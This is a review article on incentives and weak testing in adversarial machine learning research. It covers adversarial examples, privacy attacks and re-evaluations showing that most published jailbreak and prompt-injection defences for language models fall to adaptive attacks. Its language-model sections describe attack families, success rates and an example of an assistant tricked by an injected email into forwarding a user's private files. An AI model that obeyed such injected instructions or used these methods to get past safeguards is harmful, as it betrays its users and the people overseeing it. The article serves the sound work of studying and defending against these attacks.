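# Incentives in machine learning security research: why defences are published with weak tests, and what has been proposed

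## What a robustness claim says and how it is tested

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on machine learning systems and how to withstand them. A defence is a method meant to keep a system working as intended when someone tries to make it fail, such as a different way of training the model or a filter that checks each input before the model receives it. The researchers who propose a defence usually test it themselves and publish it with a robustness claim, a statement that the defence holds against a specified class of attackers, normally with a number attached. Many of these claims have failed when someone else seriously attacked the defence. Researchers disagree about why the original tests were so weak, and the disagreement centres on the tendency of the reported numbers to overstate robustness.

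### Three kinds of attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, to make a model get it wrong. In the standard illustration, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy changed a photograph of a panda by an amount too small to see (*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, 2014). The classifier, a program that assigns each image a label, labelled the original a panda with 57.7% confidence. It labelled the altered copy a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, according to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018).

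Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect using a simple linear model, which multiplies each of its *n* inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker changes every input by a tiny amount ε, each in the more harmful direction, the total shifts by ε*mn*, where *m* is the average size of a weight. A photograph contains thousands of pixel values, so invisible changes add up to a large shift in the total. The researchers argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen. Random noise of the same size has much less effect because the changes tend to cancel out. The attacker therefore has to search for a harmful combination, and the result depends on how good the search is.

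Language models brought two more kinds of attack. A jailbreak is an attempt by the user to get output that the developer trained the model to refuse. For example, a user whose request for instructions to make a poison is refused might reword it until the chatbot answers. In a prompt injection, the user is normally the victim. For example, a user asks an AI assistant to summarise their email, and the assistant follows an instruction in a stranger's message to forward the user's private files. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues explain in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a guide to the field's terms from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that this is possible because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. They call the email case indirect prompt injection, to distinguish it from cases where the user types an overriding instruction directly.

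### The threat model

No defence works against an attacker who can rewrite the model's parameters or replace a photograph of a panda with one of a gibbon. A robustness claim therefore needs a threat model, which states what the authors assume the attacker wants, knows and can change. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue that without a threat model, a claim is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

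The attacker may want any wrong label or a particular one. The maker of a malware detector, for example, worries much more about malicious files that pass as harmless than about harmless files flagged as malicious. For images, the attacker is usually allowed to change each pixel by at most ε. In the panda demonstration, ε was about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. Carlini and colleagues argue that if authors claim robustness up to a certain size of change, fooling the model with a larger change reveals something useful about it but does not break the defence.

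An attacker with white-box access knows everything about the system, including the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) and the details of the defence. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see the outputs, which sometimes include the model's confidence scores. Vassilev and colleagues call anything in between gray-box. They note that black-box attacks are the most practical, since an outsider can mount them through the ordinary interface, and that researchers study the white-box case mainly to find out how a system fares against the worst possible attacker. Another reason to study it is that a defence that withstands an attacker who knows everything also withstands one who knows less, while the reverse does not follow.

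The preference for white-box tests follows an old principle in security. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captured the system and learned its design. Only the key has to stay secret, because it is easier to replace than the design. In machine learning, Kerckhoffs's principle means that researchers should assume the attacker knows how the defence works. Carlini and colleagues allow small secrets, provided that the defender can easily replace them and that nobody can work them out by querying the system. Fresh random numbers for every input meet that standard, but a single fixed random quantity added to every output does not, because anyone who knows what the output would have been without it can recover it by subtraction.

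Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, apply the principle to language models and assume that the attacker has plenty of computing power. They do not accept a defence as secure merely because breaking it takes a day on a cluster of graphics processors. Many companies run chatbots on their own servers, where outsiders never see the filters and the company can ban users who keep probing. A company can object on these grounds, but they support only a narrower claim about attackers with black-box access, and Carlini and colleagues would not let even that claim depend on keeping the method secret.

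Testers also have to decide whether the attack should respond to the defence. A static test uses a fixed set of attacks collected before the defence existed. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence and adjusted to defeat it. Static tests take little effort and are repeatable, and a defence that fails one is clearly not robust. Passing is only weak evidence of robustness, because the attacks worked against older systems and the authors may have built the defence with those attacks in mind. Nasr and colleagues tested two defences that mark or rearrange the text a language model receives. They measured attack success rates (the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended result) as low as 1% with a benchmark's static attacks and above 95% with an adaptive search.

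### Why a weak attack gives a high score

The usual measure of robustness for image classifiers is robust accuracy, which is defined for a set of test images and a limit on what the attacker may change. True robust accuracy is the share of those images that the classifier labels correctly, both unaltered and after any change within the limit.

Testers cannot measure robustness by trying every allowed change to an image. Each colour photograph in CIFAR-10, a standard test set, is 32 pixels square and is stored as 3,072 numbers. If each number may change by up to 8 steps either way on the usual scale of 0 to 255, one photograph has up to 17^3072 allowed versions, a figure of almost 3,800 digits. Trying versions at random helps little. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. Testers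 therefore run an attack, a computer search that proposes an altered version of each image, and count how many images the classifier still gets right.

That count can only flatter the defence. Write *f* for the classifier, *y* for the correct label of an image *x*, *N*(*x*) for the set of allowed versions of *x*, and *a*(*x*) for the one version that the attack comes up with. Then:

- true robust accuracy = the share of images with *f*(*x*′) = *y* for every *x*′ in *N*(*x*)
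- measured robust accuracy = the share of images with *f*(*a*(*x*)) = *y*

Because *a*(*x*) is one of the allowed versions, every image that counts towards true robust accuracy also counts towards measured robust accuracy. The measured figure is therefore at least as high as the true one, whatever the attack.

Suppose a classifier with a defence labels all of 1,000 test images correctly when nobody interferes. Its developers run a weak attack, which makes it mislabel 400 of them, and report a robust accuracy of 60%. Another team then runs a stronger attack on the same defence, with the same images and the same limit, and makes it mislabel 950. The measured robust accuracy falls to 5%, although the defence hasn't changed. Even 5% is only an upper bound, because a better attack might succeed on some of the remaining 50 images.

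Combining attacks lowers the upper bound on robust accuracy further. If two attacks each flip 400 images and 100 of those are the same, together they flip 700, so true robust accuracy is at most 30%, although each attack alone gives a bound of 60%. Carlini and colleagues recommend counting an image as robust only if it survives every attack in the test.

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) calls the gap between a model's true risk and the risk measured with a given attack the model's "obscurity" to that attack. In the example, the gap is at least 55 percentage points. The paper's tests show that this gap can reverse the ranking of two defences. On CIFAR-10, with each pixel value changed by at most 8 steps, PixelDefend, which cleans up an image before the classifier receives it, scored 75% under the original style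 of evaluation. Adversarial training, which trains the model on attacked images, scored 47%. Stronger attacks lowered PixelDefend's score to below 10%, but adversarial training's only to just under 47%.

A weak test can inflate a robustness score, but it does not systematically inflate ordinary accuracy, the share of untouched test images that the classifier labels correctly. Uesato and colleagues explain that the average loss on a test set is an unbiased estimate of the true average, while the loss measured against one particular attack is biased downwards. Measuring ordinary accuracy on 100 images instead of 1,000 gives a less precise figure. If the true accuracy is 90%, the standard error grows from about 1 percentage point to 3, but the error is roughly as likely to lower the score as to raise it. When researchers test their own defence against attack, however, every hour they do not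 spend on the attack leaves the robustness score the same as or higher than it would have been.

A failed attack is also hard to interpret. The defence may be sound, the attack may have been set up badly, or the defence may have obfuscated gradients, a property that makes standard attacks miss errors that are still there. A robustness certificate removes this ambiguity for a given input by proving that no allowed change can flip the model's prediction, so the share of certified images is a lower bound on true robust accuracy. But Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, report that most certification methods either do not scale to large datasets or add a great deal of computation, and that a wide gap remains between what certificates prove and what attacks find. Readers of a defence paper often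 have only the upper bound given by attacks.

Researchers working on language models mostly report attack success rates, where lower is better for the defence. The inequality therefore reverses, so the measured rate is at most the rate that the best allowed attack would reach. This assumes that every counted success is real, which is easy to check for labels on photographs, but whether a chatbot's answer was harmful is a matter of judgement. Schwinn and colleagues note that testers mostly leave this judgement to another language model, which in the studies they cite was often only slightly better than guessing. A judge that counts harmless answers as harmful can push the measured rate above the true one. Nasr and colleagues checked their attacks by hand to make sure that none merely exploited a flaw in the scoring.

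### How a defence reaches its readers

The first public version of a defence is usually a preprint, a paper posted on a server such as arXiv before or without peer review. Posting early earns the authors credit for having the idea first. They then submit the paper to a conference, since machine learning researchers publish mainly through conferences with fixed deadlines. In the last weeks before a deadline, the authors, who gain if the paper is accepted, have to divide their time between developing a stronger attack to test the defence and finishing the rest of the paper.

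The conference sends the submission to reviewers, who are other researchers working as volunteers. They judge mostly from the text and seldom run the code. A reviewer who spends days trying to break a submitted defence gets little for it, since reviews are normally anonymous and nobody is hired for writing them. If the paper is accepted, its authors gain a publication that counts towards jobs and grants. If the field has a leaderboard, a public ranking of methods by their score on a shared benchmark, a high score itself brings further attention. Later authors also cite the paper when they compare their own methods with the published one.

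Re-evaluation, a test of a published defence by people who did not propose it, tends to come late in this sequence and takes a lot of work. When Athalye and two co-authors attacked a group of defences from a 2018 conference, they spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as testing them, according to Carlini and colleagues. Outsiders who succeed can take credit by publishing a refutation paper, one whose main result is that an earlier claim is wrong or unsupported. By then the researchers who proposed the defence may already have had most of the benefit of the original score.

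One explanation for weak tests is that researchers who break their own defence have no paper to publish, which gives them a reason to stop attacking it early. Carlini and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the difficulty of testing against an attacker who adapts, which even honest, careful researchers get wrong. Vassilev and colleagues point to a lack of reliable benchmarks, which leaves each team testing under its own assumptions, with results that cannot be compared. Schwinn and colleagues also argue that the research questions are defined so vaguely, especially for language models, that it is unclear what a successful defence would have to do.

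## How published defences fared when others attacked them

For almost a decade, researchers have reported that most of the defences they attack do much worse than the original papers claimed. The early examples concern image classifiers. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, attacked ten methods for detecting altered images. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, attacked nine defences from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). In 2020, Tramèr and three co-authors attacked thirteen more defences, whose authors had already tried adaptive attacks on them. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, re-evaluated defences meant to keep training data private.

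The newer re-evaluations concern language models. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) attacked eight defences in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve in a paper accepted for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, and Derya and Sunar (2026) attacked one in *Revisiting JBShield*.

| Re-evaluation | How the attackers chose the defences | What the original authors claimed | What the attackers found |
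|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | Ten detectors from the first seven papers on detection | Reliable detection, in one case of 99% of altered images | Tailored attacks evaded all ten |
| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | All nine ICLR 2018 defences with white-box claims and no proof | Robust accuracy of up to 80% | Six failed completely and one partly; two held |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | Thirteen from three conferences, to illustrate different strategies | Robustness, after the authors' own adaptive tests | All thirteen failed |
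| Aerni and colleagues, 2024 | Five varied privacy defences that nobody had yet broken | Practical privacy at higher accuracy than provable methods allow | 2 to over 50 times the leakage, for the most exposed records |
| Zhan and colleagues, 2025 | Eight defences for AI agents | Protection against indirect prompt injection | Attack success rates above 50% against all eight |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2025 | Twelve language model defences, to cover a range of techniques | Attack success rates near zero, for most | Above 90% against most |
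| Derya and Sunar, 2026 | One, JBShield | 0% in some settings | 46.2% on average against its detector, up to 30.7% against the full system |

### The selection problem

These results do not give a failure rate for defences in general, because the attackers chose their targets rather than sampling published defences at random. A team whose attack fails has little to publish, so some defences that resisted are probably missing from the record. Aerni and colleagues introduced a bias in the other direction by skipping several well-known defences that earlier attackers had already broken.

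The 2018 re-evaluation by Athalye and colleagues comes closest to giving a failure rate, because it covered a whole class of papers from one conference. Seven of the nine defences, or 78%, failed at least partly. The re-evaluation excluded two defences with proofs and one that claimed only black-box robustness. If all three had withstood attack, the share would fall to seven in twelve, or 58%. One of the seven failures is also debatable, since its authors said they had not meant their detection method as a defence. The sample is also limited to one conference in one year, when the field was young.

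A few specialists did much of this work. Nicholas Carlini is an author of four of the seven re-evaluations in the table, and Florian Tramèr of three. Less experienced attackers might have broken fewer defences, but a robustness claim is supposed to hold against experienced attackers too.

The attackers also used different standards for calling a defence broken. Athalye and colleagues reduced the robust accuracy of most defences they attacked to below 10%, while an attack on the full JBShield system still fails more than two-thirds of the time. Adding up the "broken" defences across rows would count both kinds of result as the same.

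### Image classifiers

A detector leaves the classifier as it is and flags images that someone seems to have altered, so that the system can reject them. Carlini and Wagner began with a strong general-purpose attack that was not tailored to the detectors. Six of the ten detectors did significantly worse than their authors had believed. One of these six, which reads the inner layers of the network, had caught 99% of the images altered with simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of the unaltered images.

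Carlini and Wagner's version of this detector may have been worse than the original, since they found it very hard to train. They had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors themselves because they could not get the code, even after asking the authors for it. The next stage, in which they tailored an attack to each detector, depended less on such details. These attacks evaded all ten. Five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

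One detector worked because of a quirk of its test data, the standard MNIST set of handwritten digits. Each digit is centred on an empty background, so the border pixels are nearly always exactly zero. Typical attacks changed those pixels slightly, and the detector picked up the change. Carlini and Wagner found no such detectable difference between altered and natural images in CIFAR-10, a set of photographs.

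The most effective detector runs an image through the classifier many times, switching off different random parts of the network each time, and flags the image if the answers vary. When Carlini and Wagner first attacked it with a tailored method, it caught 60% of the altered images. They traced the problem to the formula that guided their search, replaced it, and then fooled the detector 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 the attacker had to make changes about five times as large as before, though still too small to see, and Carlini and Wagner called this detector the only one of the ten that was "not completely broken". If the detector's designers had run only that first attack, they could have reported in good faith that it caught 60% of tailored attacks.

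Athalye and colleagues found a common cause behind most of the failures at ICLR. Strong attacks on image classifiers usually follow the gradient, which shows for each pixel whether a small increase would raise or lower the model's error. The attack moves every pixel a little in the harmful direction, computes the gradient again and repeats. Athalye and colleagues found that seven of the nine defences had obfuscated gradients, which arose in three ways:

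- Some defences put the image through a step that has no usable gradient, such as rounding.
- Others added randomness, so a gradient computed for one random draw was wrong for the next.
- Others repeated a computation so often that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or grew out of control.

Athalye and colleagues got the search for adversarial inputs working again, for example by replacing a step that had no useful gradient with a smooth approximation, or by averaging gradients over many random draws.

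Thermometer encoding, which rewrites each pixel value as a row of ones and zeros, belongs to the first group. The original paper combined it with adversarial training and reported a robust accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10 when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 steps. Athalye and colleagues measured 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept 47%, so the encoding had made the model less robust, apparently because the original paper's adversarial training used a weaker attack. The paper's own results contained a warning sign, because its black-box attack reduced accuracy to 67% while its white-box attack left 80%, even though a white-box attacker can do everything that a black-box attacker can.

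The original teams had put very different amounts of work into their tests. The thermometer encoding team had designed a new attack to test their defence. A second team, whose defence randomly drops parts of the network, had tested it with a single gradient step, which is a weak test when the gradient is random. A third team, whose defence randomly resizes and pads the image, had dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran an attack of that kind and reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero. All three defences failed, so failure alone does not show whether a team avoided a serious test or attempted one and fell short.

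### Privacy defences

In a membership inference attack, someone with access to a model tries to work out whether a particular record, such as one patient's scan, was in its training data. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any single record can affect the trained model, and therefore how well such an attack can work. Researchers usually get it with DP-SGD, a training method that caps each record's influence and adds random noise. Strong guarantees need so much noise that accuracy suffers, so researchers have proposed defences that offer no guarantee but are meant to leak little in practice.

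Aerni and colleagues rebuilt five of these and tuned each to at least 88% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Four came from peer-reviewed papers that aimed to protect privacy. They included the fifth, a general training technique, to show how an unusual design can interfere with a standard attack. They measured the share of training records an attacker could identify while wrongly flagging at most 0.1% of records outside the training data.

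Earlier authors had calculated the share of training records an attack identifies over the whole dataset. Aerni and colleagues show how this can mislead with a deliberately absurd defence called "name and shame", which reveals whether one chosen person's record was used for training and perfectly protects everyone else's. In a dataset of *n* records, the attacker's rate of correct identifications can exceed the rate of false ones by at most 1/*n*. With 50,000 records, the defence looks almost perfectly private, although one person has no privacy. A milder version of the problem occurs with real data. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 model, the attack identified 4% of the training records overall but the most exposed record 99.9% of the time.

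The researchers therefore planted records that imitate the most exposed ones, such as images with wrong labels, and measured leakage on those alone. Leakage was between 2 and more than 50 times as high as the average over ordinary records. Supporters of one defence, which trains the final model only on synthetic images, had sometimes argued that it was private because those images did not look like the originals. It ranked among the most private of the five defences by the usual measure but second worst on the planted records, with 72.2% identified.

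These figures combine two changes. Adapting the attack to the defence accounts for part of the increase, and it roughly tripled the leakage for two of the defences. The rest comes from a stricter standard, since the original authors had reported averages and Aerni and colleagues looked at the worst case. Even if mislabelled images are rare, Aerni and colleagues argue that people care whether a model leaks their own data, whatever happens to the average record, and that CIFAR-10 itself contains mislabelled images. Their argument is convincing for privacy, but the order-of-magnitude gap reflects the stricter standard as well as the weakness of the original attacks.

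### Language models

The 2025 re-evaluation by Nasr and colleagues covered twelve defences. Three add wording to what the model reads, three train the model on known attacks, four use a separate filter to block suspicious text, and two rely on a hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know about.

The attacks also came in four families. Gradient attacks use the model's internal calculations to choose words. Reinforcement learning attacks train a second language model to write attacks, rewarding it for the ones that work. Search attacks keep a pool of attempts and have a language model rewrite the promising ones. In the fourth family, people write the attacks by hand. Nasr and colleagues chose the attacks they expected to work best against each defence and mostly kept to the benchmarks in the original papers, so their results can't be used to rank the defences.

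Training on known attacks did not help much. Attacks succeeded 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, and 96% of the time against Meta SecAlign, whose paper had reported 2%. RPO, an automatically optimised safety instruction, failed against 98% of attacks. Three of the four filters failed at least 90% of the time, and the fourth, PIGuard, failed 71% of the time. Data Sentinel, one of the two hidden checks, failed in every case.

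MELON, the other hidden check, runs the model a second time with a different, harmless request and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions again. The search succeeded 76% of the time without information about how MELON works and 95% of the time with it, which is a rough measure of how much secrecy helps the defence.

Nasr and colleagues compared static and adaptive attacks directly on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles simulated office and travel tasks and comes across planted instructions. The gap between 1% and 95% mentioned in the previous section is for Spotlighting, which marks the text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Its size depends heavily on the underlying model. Each cell in the table below gives the success rate of AgentDojo's static attack, followed by that of the adaptive search.

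| Defence | Gemini-2.5 Pro | Meta SecAlign 70B | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 30% → 100% | 5% → 96% | 0% → 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 1% → 99% | 0% → 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% → 95% | 4% → 99% | 0% → 69% |
| PIGuard | 0% → 71% | 0% → 64% | 0% → 49% |
| MELON | 0% → 89% | 0% → 84% | 0% → 71% |

The 1% comes from adding Spotlighting to Meta SecAlign, a model whose developers had already trained it to resist injections. On Gemini-2.5 Pro, Spotlighting barely reduced even the static attack's success. On GPT-5 Mini, the static attack never worked, with or without a defence, so any new defence tested against that attack on that model would get a perfect score, even if it did nothing.

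The defences also did best on GPT-5 Mini. Spotlighting reduced the search's success rate there from 75% to 47%, which does not fit well with Nasr and colleagues' statement that prompting defences add no robustness. They believe a larger budget would achieve a high success rate on this model too, but they did not test this. PIGuard resisted attacks better than most of the other defences, but with it the agent on Gemini-2.5 Pro completed 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%.

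To test attacks by hand, Nasr and colleagues held an online competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The participants and the automated search attacked the same 29 scenarios, each a combination of task, model and defence. Together, the participants succeeded in all 29, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the participants, because a success by any one of them was enough, while the search got a single run of up to 800 queries per scenario. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios on their own. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

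Most attempts by human attackers failed, but the defences did not always make success rarer. On one version of Gemini, 11.1% of submissions worked without MELON and 0.4% with it. On another, 28.8% worked without Spotlighting and 43.7% with it. Each comparison rests on a single pair of tasks, so the exact rates matter little. But a drop like the one with MELON would matter to a company that wants to slow down casual attackers and can ban people who keep trying, even though somebody eventually got through.

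Zhan and colleagues had reached a similar result earlier in 2025 with their eight defences for agents. Some of the defences that failed had already been tested against adaptive attacks by the people who proposed them. The Data Sentinel paper had reported that the defence missed almost no injections in such tests, but Nasr and colleagues bypassed it in every case. JBShield, another such defence, looks inside the model for two signals, one for harmful content and one for a jailbreak, and flags a request only if both are strong. The JBShield paper reported that an attack modified to disturb both signals had a 0% success rate on Llama-3-8B. Derya and Sunar went through three versions of their own attack, because the simpler ones did not get past the detector consistently. The final version succeeded 46.2% of the time on average and 53.4% at best.

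Derya and Sunar then propose a replacement for JBShield. They attacked it with full knowledge of its design and report a success rate of at most 7%, with 13 times the computation. This figure deserves the same caution as JBShield's 0%, because Derya and Sunar were also testing their own defence.

Experience with attacks does not prevent these failures. David Wagner co-wrote the 2017 and 2018 re-evaluations, as well as StruQ and Meta SecAlign. Chawin Sitawarin co-wrote both StruQ and the paper by Nasr and colleagues that broke it. Not knowing about adaptive attacks therefore cannot explain every weak test. This overlap in authorship does not show which other explanation is right, because experts face the same technical difficulties and pressure to publish as everyone else.

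### The defences that held up

Both ICLR defences that survived in 2018 were forms of adversarial training. The main version, by Madry and colleagues, looks for the model's parameters θ that solve

min over θ of the average over training images of [ max over δ of ℓ(*x* + δ, *y*; θ) ]

where ℓ is the model's error on an image *x* with correct label *y*, and δ is any change within the limit ε. In practice, each round of training first attacks the current model to approximate the worst δ and then adjusts θ so that the model handles the attacked image better. Athalye and colleagues attacked the result and could not refute the authors' claim. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at 47%.

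The other defence that held up, cascade adversarial training, prepares some of its attacked images in advance on an earlier model. Its authors had claimed only 16% accuracy against changes half as large, while the main version of adversarial training kept over 70% against changes of that size. Its claim stood because they had run a strong attack themselves and reported the low result.

Even the main version mislabelled more than half of the test images under attack, while an ordinary network labels 95% of them correctly without an attack. Running an attack throughout training also takes a lot of computing, and other researchers had found the method hard to apply to ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The method protects only against roughly the kind of change used in training. These figures are from 2018, but Nasr and colleagues still singled the method out in 2025. They argue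 that training against attacks produces meaningful robustness only if the attacks are optimised afresh during training, and then only against attacks of that kind. The language model defences they broke had mostly been trained on attacks prepared beforehand.

Altered images can still fool commercial systems. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered images using publicly available models and a technique from 2016, then tested them on six commercial systems, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Attacks meant to make the systems misidentify people or to evade content filters worked between 22% and 100% of the time.

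If its proof is correct, a certified defence can't be refuted by later attacks within its stated limits, and Athalye and colleagues left the two ICLR papers with proofs out of their study. Certified defences require extra computation, however, and their guarantees are modest, as described in the previous section. Aerni and colleagues note that people often prefer adversarial training to provable methods because the resulting models are more accurate.

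Aerni and colleagues found that DP-SGD, a defence with a provable privacy guarantee, did well in their privacy tests even after they had weakened the guarantee until it was meaningless. They reduced the noise until the model reached 88% accuracy in one version and 91% in another. The usual measure of the guarantee, where about 1 is strong and higher is weaker, rose above 3,000 and above 100 million respectively. Yet the most private of the five other defences still leaked ten times as much as the 88% version. Nobody had noticed this earlier, partly because the original papers compared those defences only with DP-SGD models of at most 80% accuracy. At around 92% accuracy, DP-SGD no longer gave reasonable privacy either. The result also depends on a standard attack, because Aerni and colleagues knew of no adaptive attack that works better against DP-SGD in this setting.

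For language model agents, the nearest equivalent to a certified defence is a design that fixes the agent's actions before it reads anything untrusted. CaMeL, for example, plans its steps from the user's request alone, so an instruction hidden in an email cannot add a new step. Nasr and colleagues did not attack CaMeL or similar systems because, they said, an attack was guaranteed to fail in most of their scenarios. Five of them also co-wrote the CaMeL paper, but their reason follows from the design. They add that these systems suit only a limited set of tasks and make the agent noticeably less useful. They recommend testing such defences on tasks where the agent has to read a message before it can decide what to do next, and so cannot plan everything in advance.

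## The view that authors lose by breaking their own defence

Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, gave three causes for the failures he kept finding. Testing a defence is difficult, especially for people who come from machine learning rather than security. Conferences have too few reviewers who can recognise a weak test. Authors also have no incentive to test thoroughly.

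Carlini wrote the post after he and three colleagues had spent two months breaking the thirteen defences in the 2020 re-evaluation. He had expected testing to have clearly improved since 2018, and in one way it had. By his count, ten of the thirteen papers reported a real attempt to break the defence, whereas many earlier papers had only shown that existing attacks failed. But the attempts were too weak. Like those from 2018, the defences often had obfuscated gradients, even though their authors had argued at length that obfuscated gradients did not explain their good results.

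The argument about incentives is that the more thoroughly a team tests its own defence, the worse its likely outcome. A team that spends six months building a defence and then breaks it has nothing to publish, because conferences rarely accept negative results. If a serious attack fails, the team has much the same paper that a weaker attack would have given it, and less time for other work.

Carlini thinks evaluations are weak because good ones take time, which is limited. Authors struggle to find that time when nobody requires a strong attack and the best such an attack can produce is a negative result. He doubts that anyone deliberately tests badly for fear that a good test would get the paper rejected.

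Carlini complains that reviewers want a defence to work under every threat model, preferably with very high accuracy, and that good papers with narrower claims never get accepted. "Never" is too strong, since ICLR had accepted the paper on cascade adversarial training despite its modest claim. But a careful test often leads to a narrower claim, so authors can have a paper rejected even when their defence partly survives.

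### A model of the choice

The model below uses invented numbers to illustrate a team's choice between a thorough test of its finished defence and a light test that the defence is sure to pass.

- *V* is the value to the authors of a paper reporting that the defence works (1).
- *N* is the value of a paper reporting that it failed (0).
- *p* is the chance that a thorough attack breaks the defence (0.9).
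- *c* is the cost of thorough testing (0.1).
- *q* is the chance that reviewers reject a paper because its test is weak (0.3).
- *r* is the chance that someone publicly refutes a broken defence (0.2).
- *L* is the loss to the authors if that happens (0.5).

The two choices then pay, on average:

- thorough testing: (1 − *p*)*V* + *pN* − *c* = 0.1 + 0 − 0.1 = 0
- light testing: (1 − *q*)*V* − *prL* = 0.7 − 0.09 = 0.61

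The possible loss from a refutation applies even if the conference rejects the paper, because outsiders can also attack a preprint. For thorough testing to be worth more to authors, 0.9*N* would have to exceed 0.61, so a paper about a failed defence would have to be worth more than about 0.68 times as much to them as a paper about a successful one.

Each proposed reform changes a different term. The last column of the table shows what happens if only that term changes.

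| Reform | Term | Does thorough testing then pay more? |
|---|---|---|
| Conferences publish informative failures | *N* rises | Yes, above about 0.68 |
| Reviewers reject more weak tests | *q* rises | Only above 0.91 |
| More outsiders attack published defences | *r* rises | No, light testing still pays 0.25 if every broken defence is refuted |
| A refutation costs the authors more | *L* rises | Only above about 3.9, almost four times the value of the paper |
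| Better tools make thorough tests cheaper | *c* falls | No, thorough testing pays 0.1 even if it is free |
| Employers and funders count papers less | *V* falls | No, but halving *V* reduces the gap from 0.61 to 0.31 |
| Teams start from more promising ideas | *p* falls | Only below about 0.22 |

Smaller changes can work together. If reviewers rejected half of the papers with weak tests and outsiders refuted half of the broken defences, *N* would only have to exceed 0.31.

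The size of *N* depends on what conferences accept. *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (2024) argues that the field publishes almost only positive results, that this gives researchers bad incentives, and that the field should welcome negative results. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, suggest that reviewers ask whether they might have accepted a paper if the authors had done a worse job. A reviewer who rejects a defence because the authors broke it with a strong attack, but would have accepted it if they had tested only a weaker one, penalises them for testing thoroughly.

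Psychology offers some evidence that researchers report positive results less often when publication is guaranteed. Some psychology journals accept Registered Reports, studies they commit to publishing whatever the results. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a comparison by Scheel and colleagues, in which 96% of 152 standard papers reported positive results but only 44% of 71 Registered Reports did. Some of that gap may exist because researchers who choose the format also choose riskier hypotheses.

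With a similar guarantee for defences, *N* would equal *V* and thorough testing would be worth 0.9. But a team testing its own defence cannot fully describe an adaptive attack in advance, because it adjusts the attack as it learns how the defence responds. Reviewers would also have to judge whether the idea was worth testing. At *N* = 0.7, a team could propose a defence it knew to be hopeless, break it and still have a net gain of 0.6.

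In the model, the incentive also depends on how confident the authors are. A team that thinks a thorough attack has only a 10% chance of succeeding expects 0.8 from thorough testing and 0.69 from light testing, so it should test thoroughly. If reviewers never reject light tests, the expected value of light testing rises to 0.99, and even a confident, honest team gains nothing by doing more. Carlini's account is about authors who believe in their work, and it fits them best if reviewers accept light tests.

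In practice, a team that breaks its defence during development can also repair it and try again, which makes thorough testing more attractive than it is in the model. But a team that alternates between attacks and repairs will tend to stop when an attack fails. That failure may mean that the defence has become robust, or only that the team has run out of ideas for attacking it.

### Selection for weak methods

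*The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) argues that methods can deteriorate even if no researcher responds to incentives. Research groups differ in how carefully they work. Groups that publish more place more students in jobs, and those students take their supervisors' methods with them. If less careful methods produce more papers, they spread, even when everyone involved is honest and trying to do good research.

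Smaldino and McElreath simulated 100 laboratories that test hypotheses and publish new findings only when the result is positive. Each laboratory has a power *W*, the chance that it confirms a true hypothesis, and an effort level *e* between 1 and 100. It wrongly confirms a false hypothesis with probability

*α* = *W* / (1 + (1 − *W*)*e*)

More effort means fewer false findings but slows the laboratory down. At regular intervals an old laboratory closes, and the most successful of ten laboratories picked at random founds a new one, which inherits the founder's methods with small random changes.

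In the main simulations, one hypothesis in ten is true and *W* is 0.8. A laboratory confirms 5% of false hypotheses at the initial effort level of 75, and 67% at the minimum effort of 1. By the model's formulas, the low-effort laboratory completes 1.6 times as many studies as the high-effort one and publishes almost nine times as many positive results. About 88% of its positive results are false, compared with 36% for the high-effort laboratory. Over many generations, effort falls towards the minimum.

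In research on defences, the hypothesis is that a defence works, and effort is the strength of the attack used to test it. A student who learns to run three standard attacks will finish more papers than one who learns to spend months on an adaptive attack. If hiring committees mainly count papers, the first student is more likely to go on to train others.

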